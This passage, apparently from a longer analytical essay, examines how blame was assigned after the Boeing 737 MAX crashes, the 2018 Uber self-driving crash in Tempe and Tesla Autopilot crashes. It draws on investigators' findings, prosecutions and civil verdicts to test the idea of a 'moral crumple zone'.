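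Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but the test was easier than the problem the two accident crews faced. Its engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would have moved it, and the test pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the force on the column and noticed the nose going down. The engineers did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, so the test pilots did not get the stick shaker or the messages "IAS DISAGREE" and "ALT DISAGREE", which appear when the airspeed or altitude readings on the two sides differ. All of these warnings occurred on both accident flights and on the Lion Air flight the day before the Lion Air crash.

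The tests also left out repeated activations. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed these and decided that they were no worse than a single activation, because pilots would trim out each movement. According to KNKT, the tests covered only the 0.6 degrees of movement that MCAS could command at high speed, not the 2.5 degrees that Boeing later allowed at low speed. The NTSB notes that after that change Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator and kept the rating, but KNKT gives more detail about what the pilots did not test.

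The accident crews reacted quickly. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation. But he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had run for its full ten seconds, and he took eight seconds the next time. KNKT found this understandable because pilots first notice the force on the column, not the software causing it. The fault also didn't look like a typical runaway stabilizer, because MCAS stopped and started instead of moving the stabilizer continuously. The noise of the stick shaker may also have drowned out the trim wheel. The crew on the previous flight worked out what to do, so Boeing was right that pilots could recover, but it took them 220 seconds.

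These assumptions also affected the airplane's design. A "hazardous" rating would have required a failure rate below one in ten million, which generally means using two sensors. The "major" rating allowed one in 100,000 and required a less rigorous analysis of what could go wrong. KNKT thought Boeing should have foreseen sensor failures, since 737s had experienced 25 stick shaker activations during or shortly after takeoff in 17 years, most of them from bad angle-of-attack readings. The certification argument is stronger here than for Flight 447, because Boeing's confidence in pilots was part of the reason a single bad sensor could set off MCAS.

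The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to redo the MAX's assessments to take account of every alert that pilots might face, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not react as assumed. It wanted makers of other large airliners to do the same, and the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and require manufacturers to use them. Finally, it asked the FAA to set standards for systems that show pilots which action comes first when many alarms go off, and to require airliners to have them. The need for better methods was already known in 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and the industry reported that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make mistakes with a particular design.

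### From the crews to Boeing

A month after the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a statement picking out facts from KNKT's preliminary findings that suggested pilot error and poor maintenance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later charged that, by then, Boeing's own review had found MCAS to be a safety issue and the company was already redesigning it. In 2022 Boeing and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, settled the charges for $200 million and $1 million respectively, without admitting or denying them.

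After the second crash, Muilenburg said that the crews had not completely followed procedures in some cases. Sam Graves, a senior Republican congressman and a pilot, told a hearing in May 2019 that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. Ethiopia's transport minister had already said that the crew of Flight 302 had followed the manufacturer's procedures. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that he had tried the accident scenario in a simulator and, even knowing what was coming, could see how the crews had run out of time.

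By then regulators around the world had grounded the MAX. In September 2019 NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between Boeing's assumptions and what the crews experienced, but he stressed that the NTSB had not analyzed the pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. KNKT's final report a month later listed nine contributing factors, without ranking them. Five concern the design, certification and manuals, three concern maintenance and record-keeping, and one concerns how the crew flew, used checklists and communicated. Instructors had noticed these weaknesses in both pilots during training.

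The Ethiopian investigators went further and gave MCAS as the only probable cause. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments after the Ethiopian bureau left them out of its report. It objected that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. The BEA also published separate comments (Flightradar24). John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, said investigators should have explored more fully why the crew failed to act (AviationPros, *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*). Investigators were arguing over whether the official report was too easy on the pilots, the reverse of the usual complaint about a moral crumple zone.

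### The criminal and civil cases

In January 2021 US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA and agreed to defer the prosecution in return for $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. They attributed the deception to two of the company's technical pilots, who dealt with the FAA over manuals and training, and said senior management had not facilitated it.

One of the two, Mark Forkner, went on trial. He was chief technical pilot for the MAX, though press reports often called him a test pilot. Prosecutors accused him of discovering in 2016 that MCAS could operate at low speeds and hiding this from the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed. He had written to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him of the change and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March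 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. No other individual has stood trial over the crashes.

In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken its side of the deal. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea agreement. In 2025 the department agreed to drop the case for about $1.1 billion in payments and investments. The judge disagreed with that decision but dismissed the case in November. Boeing has probably escaped a trial for good, according to Wicho (2025) in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*, a post on the Spanish blog Microsiervos.

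The civil cases continue. Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in 2021, and the families gave up their claims to punitive damages, so juries decide only how much compensation to award. On August 12, 2026, a court announced that a jury had awarded $29 million to the family of an Irish engineer who worked for the United Nations, according to Lecourrier.vn's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026). His family was the third to take its case before a federal jury in Illinois (Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*). In a separate case, a federal appeals court ruled that investors who say Boeing concealed the MAX's safety problems had not met the standard for suing as a class (Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*).

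### Where Elish's pattern fits

The Lion Air pilots met Elish's conditions for a moral crumple zone. Their accident was sudden and highly publicized, they knew that something was wrong, and MCAS worked as designed on the data it received. Boeing's early statements also fit her pattern. A second crash of the same kind, which her theory does not cover, probably protected the pilots' reputations, because one crew's mistakes are a poor explanation for similar accidents at two airlines. It also helped that Boeing had kept MCAS out of the manuals, which made it hard to argue that the Lion Air crew should have known what was happening.

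Forkner falls outside Elish's definition because he was not operating the airplane. But he did not control the design of MCAS, and the FAA had accepted Boeing's proposal to leave it out of the manuals. A conviction would therefore have put much of the blame for a shared decision on one employee.

The redesign supports Elish's wider point that the original system left too much to the pilots. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. When KNKT published its final report, Boeing explained that MCAS can act only once for each high reading and that pilots can always override it by pulling on the column. Boeing's engineers could have built in these protections from the start, so that pilots would not have had to diagnose a failed sensor within seconds.

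## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. It was the first fatal crash involving an autonomous test vehicle. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and had been looking down, whereas the pilots of Flight 447 and the two 737 MAXs were fighting to control their airplanes when they crashed. Prosecutors cleared Uber and charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to a lesser offense in 2023. Her case is a harder test of Elish's idea than the airplane crashes, because the evidence that the operator was at fault is much stronger.

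### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted the Volvo with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software did all the driving on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. Uber was aiming for automated driving that didn't require anyone to watch the road, but during testing an operator had to watch it constantly, with her hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The sequence below comes from the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

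| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object; assumes it is stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
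| 1.5 | Back to "other", now partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle" again, fully in the car's path; recognizes an emergency and holds back braking | Looks up about now |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | Disengages when she takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

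Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the software was not designed to account for pedestrians doing that. It could predict such a crossing only from the measured movement of someone it kept classifying as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It assumed that an unknown object would stay still, and that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would travel along that lane. As a result, the sensors tracked Herzberg across the road for about four seconds while the software kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's way.

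The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the car then did so little. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared (m/s²), about 70 percent of the acceleration of gravity, or braking that built up faster than a set rate. In an emergency the software held back the brakes for one second, because Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. That second gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car made no sound when it began. Afterwards the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a crash. When the software recognized the emergency, only 1.2 seconds remained before impact, and at the permitted build-up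 rate the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

The system did not warn Vasquez to take over until a fifth of a second before impact. About 19 minutes earlier, it had alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later, then switched the system back on. That episode showed her that the software could not always drive by itself, but it may also have led her to expect a timely warning whenever she needed to take over.

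### How much warning an operator needed

A calculation shows how late the alert was. Suppose the car travels at a steady 45 mph, or about 20 meters per second, and the operator is watching the road. The operator takes 1.5 seconds to react to a hazard, during which the car covers 30 meters, and then brakes at 7 m/s², the hardest braking Uber allowed its software. Stopping from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes *v*²/(2*a*), which here is 400/14, or about 29 meters. The total is 59 meters, which the car would cover in about three seconds without braking. An operator who noticed Herzberg three seconds before the collision could therefore have stopped just short of her.

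The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 112 meters away, nearly twice the distance the operator needed to stop. Vasquez looked up with about 20 meters left, which is less than the car covers while a driver reacts. The alert sounded when the car was about four meters away.

The NTSB did not assume that a person would have seen Herzberg as early as the radar did, because the car was still coming out of a curve, where drivers mostly look along their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 meters away, and from then on Herzberg was where an attentive driver would normally look. On the assumptions above, an operator who saw Herzberg at that point would have stopped 15 meters short. An operator who took 2.5 seconds to react would not have stopped in time at 7 m/s², but would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39.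 Police found that the Volvo could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, and at that rate even the slower operator would just have stopped in time.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. This estimate looks cautious because the agency seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop from the time until impact. A car that brakes steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time, so the operator had about a second more. In *Defendant’s Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, did the same subtraction and argued that she would have had only 1.8 seconds to see Herzberg and react. The true figure is probably above 2.5 seconds.

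Herzberg was walking from the driver's side, and the damage to the Volvo was slightly toward the passenger side, so she had already crossed more than half the car's width when it hit her. If the safety driver had slowed down without stopping, the car would have arrived a little later and might have missed her.

### What Uber had removed

The Volvo's factory-installed City Safety system warns the driver of an imminent collision and brakes automatically if the driver does not react. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

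Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. City Safety would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car missed her, because it slowed enough for her to get across. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations were the manufacturer's own and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organization, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

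Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator sat behind the wheel and watched the road while the other used a laptop to note anything unusual that the software did. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes simpler to enter, and it gave both jobs to one operator so that it could run more cars. An Uber spokesman told reporters that the second operator had been there only to handle data, not for safety. The NTSB disagreed because a second operator could have spotted a hazard and would have reminded the first to pay attention, whereas a lone operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

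These decisions left one person's attention as the last safeguard, and Uber rarely checked whether operators were paying attention. A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors usually looked at the video only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews caught 18 operators breaking the company's ban on phone use, and Uber fired nine of them and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's videos before the crash. The self-driving division had no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no background in safety management.

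Uber also knew that people crossed roads outside crosswalks. It had used motorized dummies on a closed course to train operators to watch for them, and its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its software could not handle this foreseeable hazard, so the company left it to the operators.

Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, about nine months after the crash. It kept City Safety on, put a second operator back in each car and limited the speed to 25 mph. A new camera system sounded a chime if the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber had also changed the radar frequency to stop the interference, removed the one-second delay and programmed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and did not hit Herzberg.

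### The probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk with methamphetamine in her blood and the Arizona Department of Transportation's inadequate oversight of the testing. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test if a person was in the car.

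The NTSB named Vasquez first, but it does not assign blame. Under its regulations, its investigations find facts and do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Most of its findings concern Uber, Arizona and federal regulators, as do all of its recommendations except one, which is addressed to an association of state motor vehicle agencies.

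Visual Expert, a website on human factors, objects that the NTSB's conclusion "directly contradicted their own analysis", in which the agency wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The conclusion and the analysis are compatible, since people can be bad at monitoring and a lapse in monitoring can still have led directly to this crash. The objection is fairer as a complaint about emphasis. If the lapse was typical, Uber's decision to depend on a lone monitor explains at least as much of the crash as the lapse does.

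The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, made a similar point in a concurring statement, calling the crash "predictable and avoidable." He said Vasquez streamed a TV show while supervising the test car because she had already driven the route 73 times without trouble. He saw the same complacency in Uber's managers, who dropped the second operator when the cars were performing well.

### Uber cleared, Vasquez charged

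The first official comment was sympathetic to Vasquez. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the collision would have been difficult for a human or an automated driver to avoid, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. The chief had watched the car's video, which the NTSB later found made the road look much darker than it was. In a police test at the site, an officer driving the same Volvo at walking pace could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away.

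Opinion changed in June 2018, when the police released a 318-page report. *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming 'The Voice' on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018) reports that the police alleged Vasquez had been streaming a TV show on her phone and had not looked at the road until half a second before the impact, somewhat later than the NTSB's estimate. The police now called the crash "entirely avoidable" (Insurance Journal, 2019). As with Flight 447, people assigned blame based on the most vivid evidence. The camera inside the car had filmed Vasquez's eyes, while the NTSB's investigation revealed Uber's decisions about brakes and staffing more slowly.

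Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so the criminal case went to Yavapai County. On March 4, 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She sent the rest of the case back to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Polk gave no reasons in her letter for this conclusion about Uber, and the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further explanation.

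Polk cleared Uber more than eight months before the NTSB published its findings on the company's safety culture. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on August 27, 2020, nine months after the findings came out, and she pleaded not guilty on September 15, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Operator of self-driving Uber that struck, killed Tempe woman pleads not guilty*. Announcing the charge, Maricopa County Attorney Allister Adel said that "distracted driving is an issue of great importance in our community", the Phoenix station KTAR reported.

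Vasquez's lawyers objected to this comparison. Negligent homicide in Arizona requires a gross deviation from the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Kratter and Morrison argued that the grand jury should have compared her with other people who monitor automated cars rather than with ordinary drivers. They said the jurors had never heard of automation complacency, the missing second operator or Volvo's disabled brakes. The jurors also had not heard about an Uber program manager who called the police after the crash to say that the focus on Vasquez ignored the company's disregard for safety.

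### The disputed phone

The lawyers also denied that Vasquez had been watching television. She had two phones in the car. They said the one near her right knee, where she kept looking, was her work phone, which had a black case and no Hulu app. They said her personal phone, in a gold case, was on the passenger seat playing *The Voice* through the car's speakers, and that she was only listening, which Uber allowed. By their account, she was looking down at Slack, the messaging program Uber's headquarters used to keep in touch with operators, who risked a reprimand if they did not follow the messages.

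The lawyers based this partly on the video from inside the car. They said it shows Vasquez taking out a black phone at the start of the shift and, after the crash, picking up a gold one from what appears to be the passenger seat. In *Demand For Dismissal* (Kratter and Morrison, 2022), a letter to the county attorney, they complained that prosecutors had never rebutted this. The prosecutors had replied only that Vasquez could present her "alternative account of the events" at trial.

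Her first account does not match the claim that she was reading Slack. She told NTSB investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, her company phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it. There was also no record to confirm that she was reading Slack, which her lawyers believed was because the police software of 2018 could not recover Slack messages from a phone. A detective told the grand jury that she sometimes smiled or laughed while looking down, which is slightly better evidence that she was watching a TV show than reading work messages, but does not establish which she was doing.

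The dispute affects Uber's share of the blame more than it helps Vasquez. The company's written policy banned phone use in a moving car. If it also expected operators to keep up with messages on a phone, its instructions conflicted and it caused part of the distraction. Even so, Vasquez spent about a third of the driving time looking down, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on the same section of road about 23 minutes before the crash, and it is hard to believe that any message took that long to read.

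Neither version was tested at trial. On July 28, 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The offense was an undesignated felony, which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanor if she completed her probation. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. One of them, Albert Morrison, told the judge that Uber should share the blame, because once the company put her in the car alone it was "not a question of if but when".

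### Did Vasquez deserve the blame?

Prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Considerable evidence supports this. Uber had trained her to expect pedestrians in the road and had told operators not to use phones. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes a poster in Uber's garage that showed a driver staring at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait". Vasquez looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash, and she had a clear view of Herzberg for as long as the sensors did. If this made her negligent, people did not misattribute responsibility to her, and she does not fit Elish's definition of a moral crumple zone.

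*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, asks whether anyone in Vasquez's situation could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. No one could, but her job did not require it. She had to watch the road, and an operator who did so would have had about three seconds to respond. The main difference between Vasquez and the MAX pilots is that she only had to see a person in the road and brake, while they had to diagnose a fault that Boeing had not described to the Lion Air crew at all.

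Complacency is a better argument that the blame was misplaced. Uber asked one person to watch the road for hours while a machine drove almost perfectly, and research had long shown that people do this badly. Kratter and Morrison went further, claiming that if inattention is a typical result of automation, it cannot by definition be a gross deviation from reasonable care. That does not follow, because people routinely do things a reasonable person would not, such as speeding. Complacency also explains a wandering mind better than it explains a phone propped within view before the drive. Still, 73 uneventful trips must have made looking down seem much safer than it was. In an ordinary car, a driver who looked away for 26 seconds on a city road would probably have crashed or frightened herself into looking up.

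Vasquez's lawyers also stressed that she had not been told, and did not know, that Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic braking or that Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks. This lessens her blame somewhat, since she may have thought she was taking a smaller risk, but it does not remove her blame, because operators were there to catch whatever the software missed. Devitt's exception for self-inflicted ignorance also applies, since Vasquez missed Herzberg because she was not looking.

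The most convincing position is that Vasquez was negligent and that others got off too lightly. Her fault does not reduce Uber's, because blame is not a fixed quantity. Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had watched the road, or if Uber had left City Safety on. Volvo's simulations make the link between Uber's decision and Herzberg's death clearer than any of the causal links for which the Paris court convicted Airbus and Air France. Arizona's transportation department also let Uber test without any review of its safety plans, and 20 months after the crash the state still did not require one.

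On this view Vasquez was partly a moral crumple zone. She had real control over the outcome and deserved some blame, but only she was prosecuted. She was also easy to blame because she had served more than four years in prison for earlier felonies. Kratter and Morrison quote an unnamed Uber engineer who told a journalist that the company had blamed Herzberg, who was homeless, and a safety driver with a criminal record, though "we all knew Perception was broken". Perception was the part of the software that identified objects.

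Uber was not prosecuted, but it compensated the family, lost its permission to test in Arizona and ended its program there. A prosecution might have failed, since a jury could have decided, as the Paris trial court did, that corporate carelessness was too remote from the death. But Polk's decision not to charge the company meant that no jury considered the question. She made that decision without the NTSB's final findings and did not explain it to the public.

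## Tesla's driver assistance and its drivers

Uber paid Rafaela Vasquez to watch the road in Tempe. Tesla's customers do a similar job in cars they have bought, and no employer trains them or checks on them. Tesla's two main driver assistance systems are Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane at a set speed and slows down for traffic ahead, and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also makes turns, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights. Despite its name, FSD still requires the driver to watch the road throughout. When a Tesla crashes with either system on, the driver usually had the last chance to prevent the crash and had agreed in advance to take responsibility.

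### What the driver agrees to

Drivers must accept a notice on the car's screen before they first use Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot. By accepting it, they promise to keep their hands on the wheel and to stay in control of the car and responsible for it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, likewise wrote in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) that "the driver remains fully responsible at all times for driving the vehicle".

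The driver's promise does not fully protect Tesla. Pedestrians and people in other cars never accepted Tesla's terms, so they can still sue the company. NHTSA can also find a car defective even if its driver misused it, particularly if the misuse was foreseeable. According to the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog, Tesla's instructions tell drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic. But the software let them switch it on elsewhere.

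### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation in August 2021 because Teslas using Autopilot had repeatedly hit fire trucks, police cars and other vehicles stopped at the scenes of earlier accidents. Its report, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), covers 16 such crashes, including some with road maintenance trucks. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact. Collision warnings came on in most of the crashes, but only immediately before impact. Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half.

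In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. NHTSA had more detailed data on 11 crashes, and none of those drivers tried to avoid the collision between five and two seconds before it. Yet the cars had detected hands on the wheel in all 11, and in nine of them the system that checks whether drivers are paying attention gave no alert until the last minute before the collision, if it gave one at all.

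At 70 mph, a car covers about 31 meters per second. With the 1.5-second reaction time and the braking assumed for Tempe, a driver needs about 117 meters to stop, a distance the car covers in 3.7 seconds without braking. In a typical crash of this kind, a driver watching the road would therefore have had time to stop, but one who waited for Autopilot to disengage would not have reached the brake before impact.

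NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 with a much larger analysis, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). It covered 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on, or there was too little information. In the largest remaining group, 211 crashes that killed 14 people, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. For 109 of these, NHTSA could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

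| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Distance covered at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 313 meters or more |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 156 to 313 meters |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 63 to 156 meters |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | Under 63 meters |

In 82 percent of the 135 crashes for which NHTSA had data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

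A prosecutor could use these figures against most of the drivers, but NHTSA used them to criticize Autopilot, because the drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's own test of whether they were paying attention. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" that combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with few restrictions on Autopilot's use. It also criticized the name Autopilot, which suggests that the driver is not in control. Other carmakers preferred words like "assist".

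Autopilot's response to steering could cause a different kind of accident. If the driver turned the wheel far enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control kept the car moving. In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, drivers seem to have started a handover this way without realizing it, and 43 of those cars crashed within five seconds. NHTSA attributed the crashes to inattentive drivers combined with Autopilot's design, which seems fair. An attentive driver would have seen the car leaving its lane, but most of these drivers had only a few seconds to notice. The other carmakers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed steering.

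In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car it had equipped with Autopilot, conceding that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls might not be enough for a system that drivers must constantly supervise. In its summary closing the investigation, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

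The investigation examined crashes but not trips that ended safely, so it cannot show whether Autopilot makes driving safer or more dangerous overall. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because Tesla's cars mostly report a crash to the company only if an airbag or a similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that police report.

### Does Autopilot switch off to avoid liability?

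The technology site TweakTown reported NHTSA's finding about the last second before a crash under the headline *Damning report claims Tesla shuts off Autopilot right before a crash*. Many people concluded that Tesla had designed Autopilot to switch off so that the company could deny that Autopilot had been driving.

NHTSA's documents do not support that conclusion. They give the average time at which Autopilot disengaged but not the reason. The cause may be innocent, such as a driver grabbing the wheel or braking at the last moment, or the software no longer being able to find a safe path. An average is also little evidence of what happened in any single crash.

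Switching off in the last second before impact would not keep a crash out of the statistics either. Since 2021 NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes if driver assistance was on in the 30 seconds before impact. Its current investigation of FSD in poor visibility uses a 15-second window (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Tesla has said that its published safety figures count a crash if Autopilot was on in the last five seconds.

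Tesla also has little to gain in court from Autopilot disengaging before a crash, because its terms make the driver responsible whether the system is on or off. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida lawsuit over a fatal crash in 2019, the jury held Tesla partly liable even though Autopilot had disengaged shortly before impact.

None of this rules out such a motive on Tesla's part. Only its software or internal records could settle that. A late disengagement can also mislead the public, because a company can truthfully say that the system was off at impact. But access to the car's data probably matters more. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* accused Tesla of withholding crash data that their expert later recovered from the car's computer. According to the electric-car news site Electrek, the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" conduct in the case.

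### The prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad

On December 29, 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot came off a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic. Both people in the Civic, Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez, died. In October 2021 prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, who worked for a limousine service, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. These were thought to be the first felony charges in the United States against a driver who had been using a widely sold driver assistance system. Prosecutors did not mention Autopilot in the charging documents.

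At a preliminary hearing in 2022, a Tesla engineer testified that the car had sensed a hand on the wheel. But the car's data showed that Riad had not braked in the six minutes before the crash. A police officer said that several signs warned drivers to slow down as the freeway ended. The judge found enough evidence for a trial. Riad pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but in June 2023 he received two years' probation. Relatives of the victims also sued Riad and Tesla.

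The signs and the red light gave an attentive driver plenty of time to slow down. They are stronger evidence against Riad than the six minutes without braking, which is normal on a freeway with cruise control. The best argument in his defense, which NHTSA later made about Autopilot in general, is that the car treated a hand on the wheel as a sign of attention, so it was unlikely to warn him. Because of the plea, no jury decided how much that mattered, and prosecutors did not charge Tesla.

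### Benavides v. Tesla

Eight months before the Gardena crash, on April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida. On a two-lane road in Key Largo, he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car, which was on Autopilot, went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

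Before the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida wrote that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but had not sounded a warning or used its emergency brakes. Both sides agreed that Autopilot disengaged about 1.65 seconds before the collision, with a visual alert and no stated cause. The car traveled about 46 meters in that time, and even a driver who saw the alert immediately would have spent nearly all of that time reacting. McGee was looking for his phone.

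Tesla said the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology". It told NPR (2025) that the cause was a distracted driver who was "pressing the accelerator, speeding and overriding the car's system". The company pointed out that McGee had accepted responsibility. On appeal, Tesla argues that the Model S had no design defect and that Florida law does not let a jury hold the company liable for a driver's error, according to the car trade outlet CBT News.

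The plaintiffs did not deny that McGee was at fault, but their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do and had deployed it recklessly. Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial, writing that a reasonable jury could find Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximize profit.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, as the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog (2025) reported. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks down what Tesla owes:

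- **Compensation:** $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo.
- **Punitive damages:** $200 million, split between them.

The compensation reflects only Tesla's one-third share of the blame, which implies that the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla had turned down their offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

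Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or cut the award. She refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Reuters, via Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) page lists the appeal as pending.

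Several groups have asked the appeals court to side with Tesla. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), one of the foundation's lawyers argues that a $200 million punishment has no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on how bad a company's own conduct was, and a jury could think Tesla contributed less to the crash than McGee did but still behaved recklessly.

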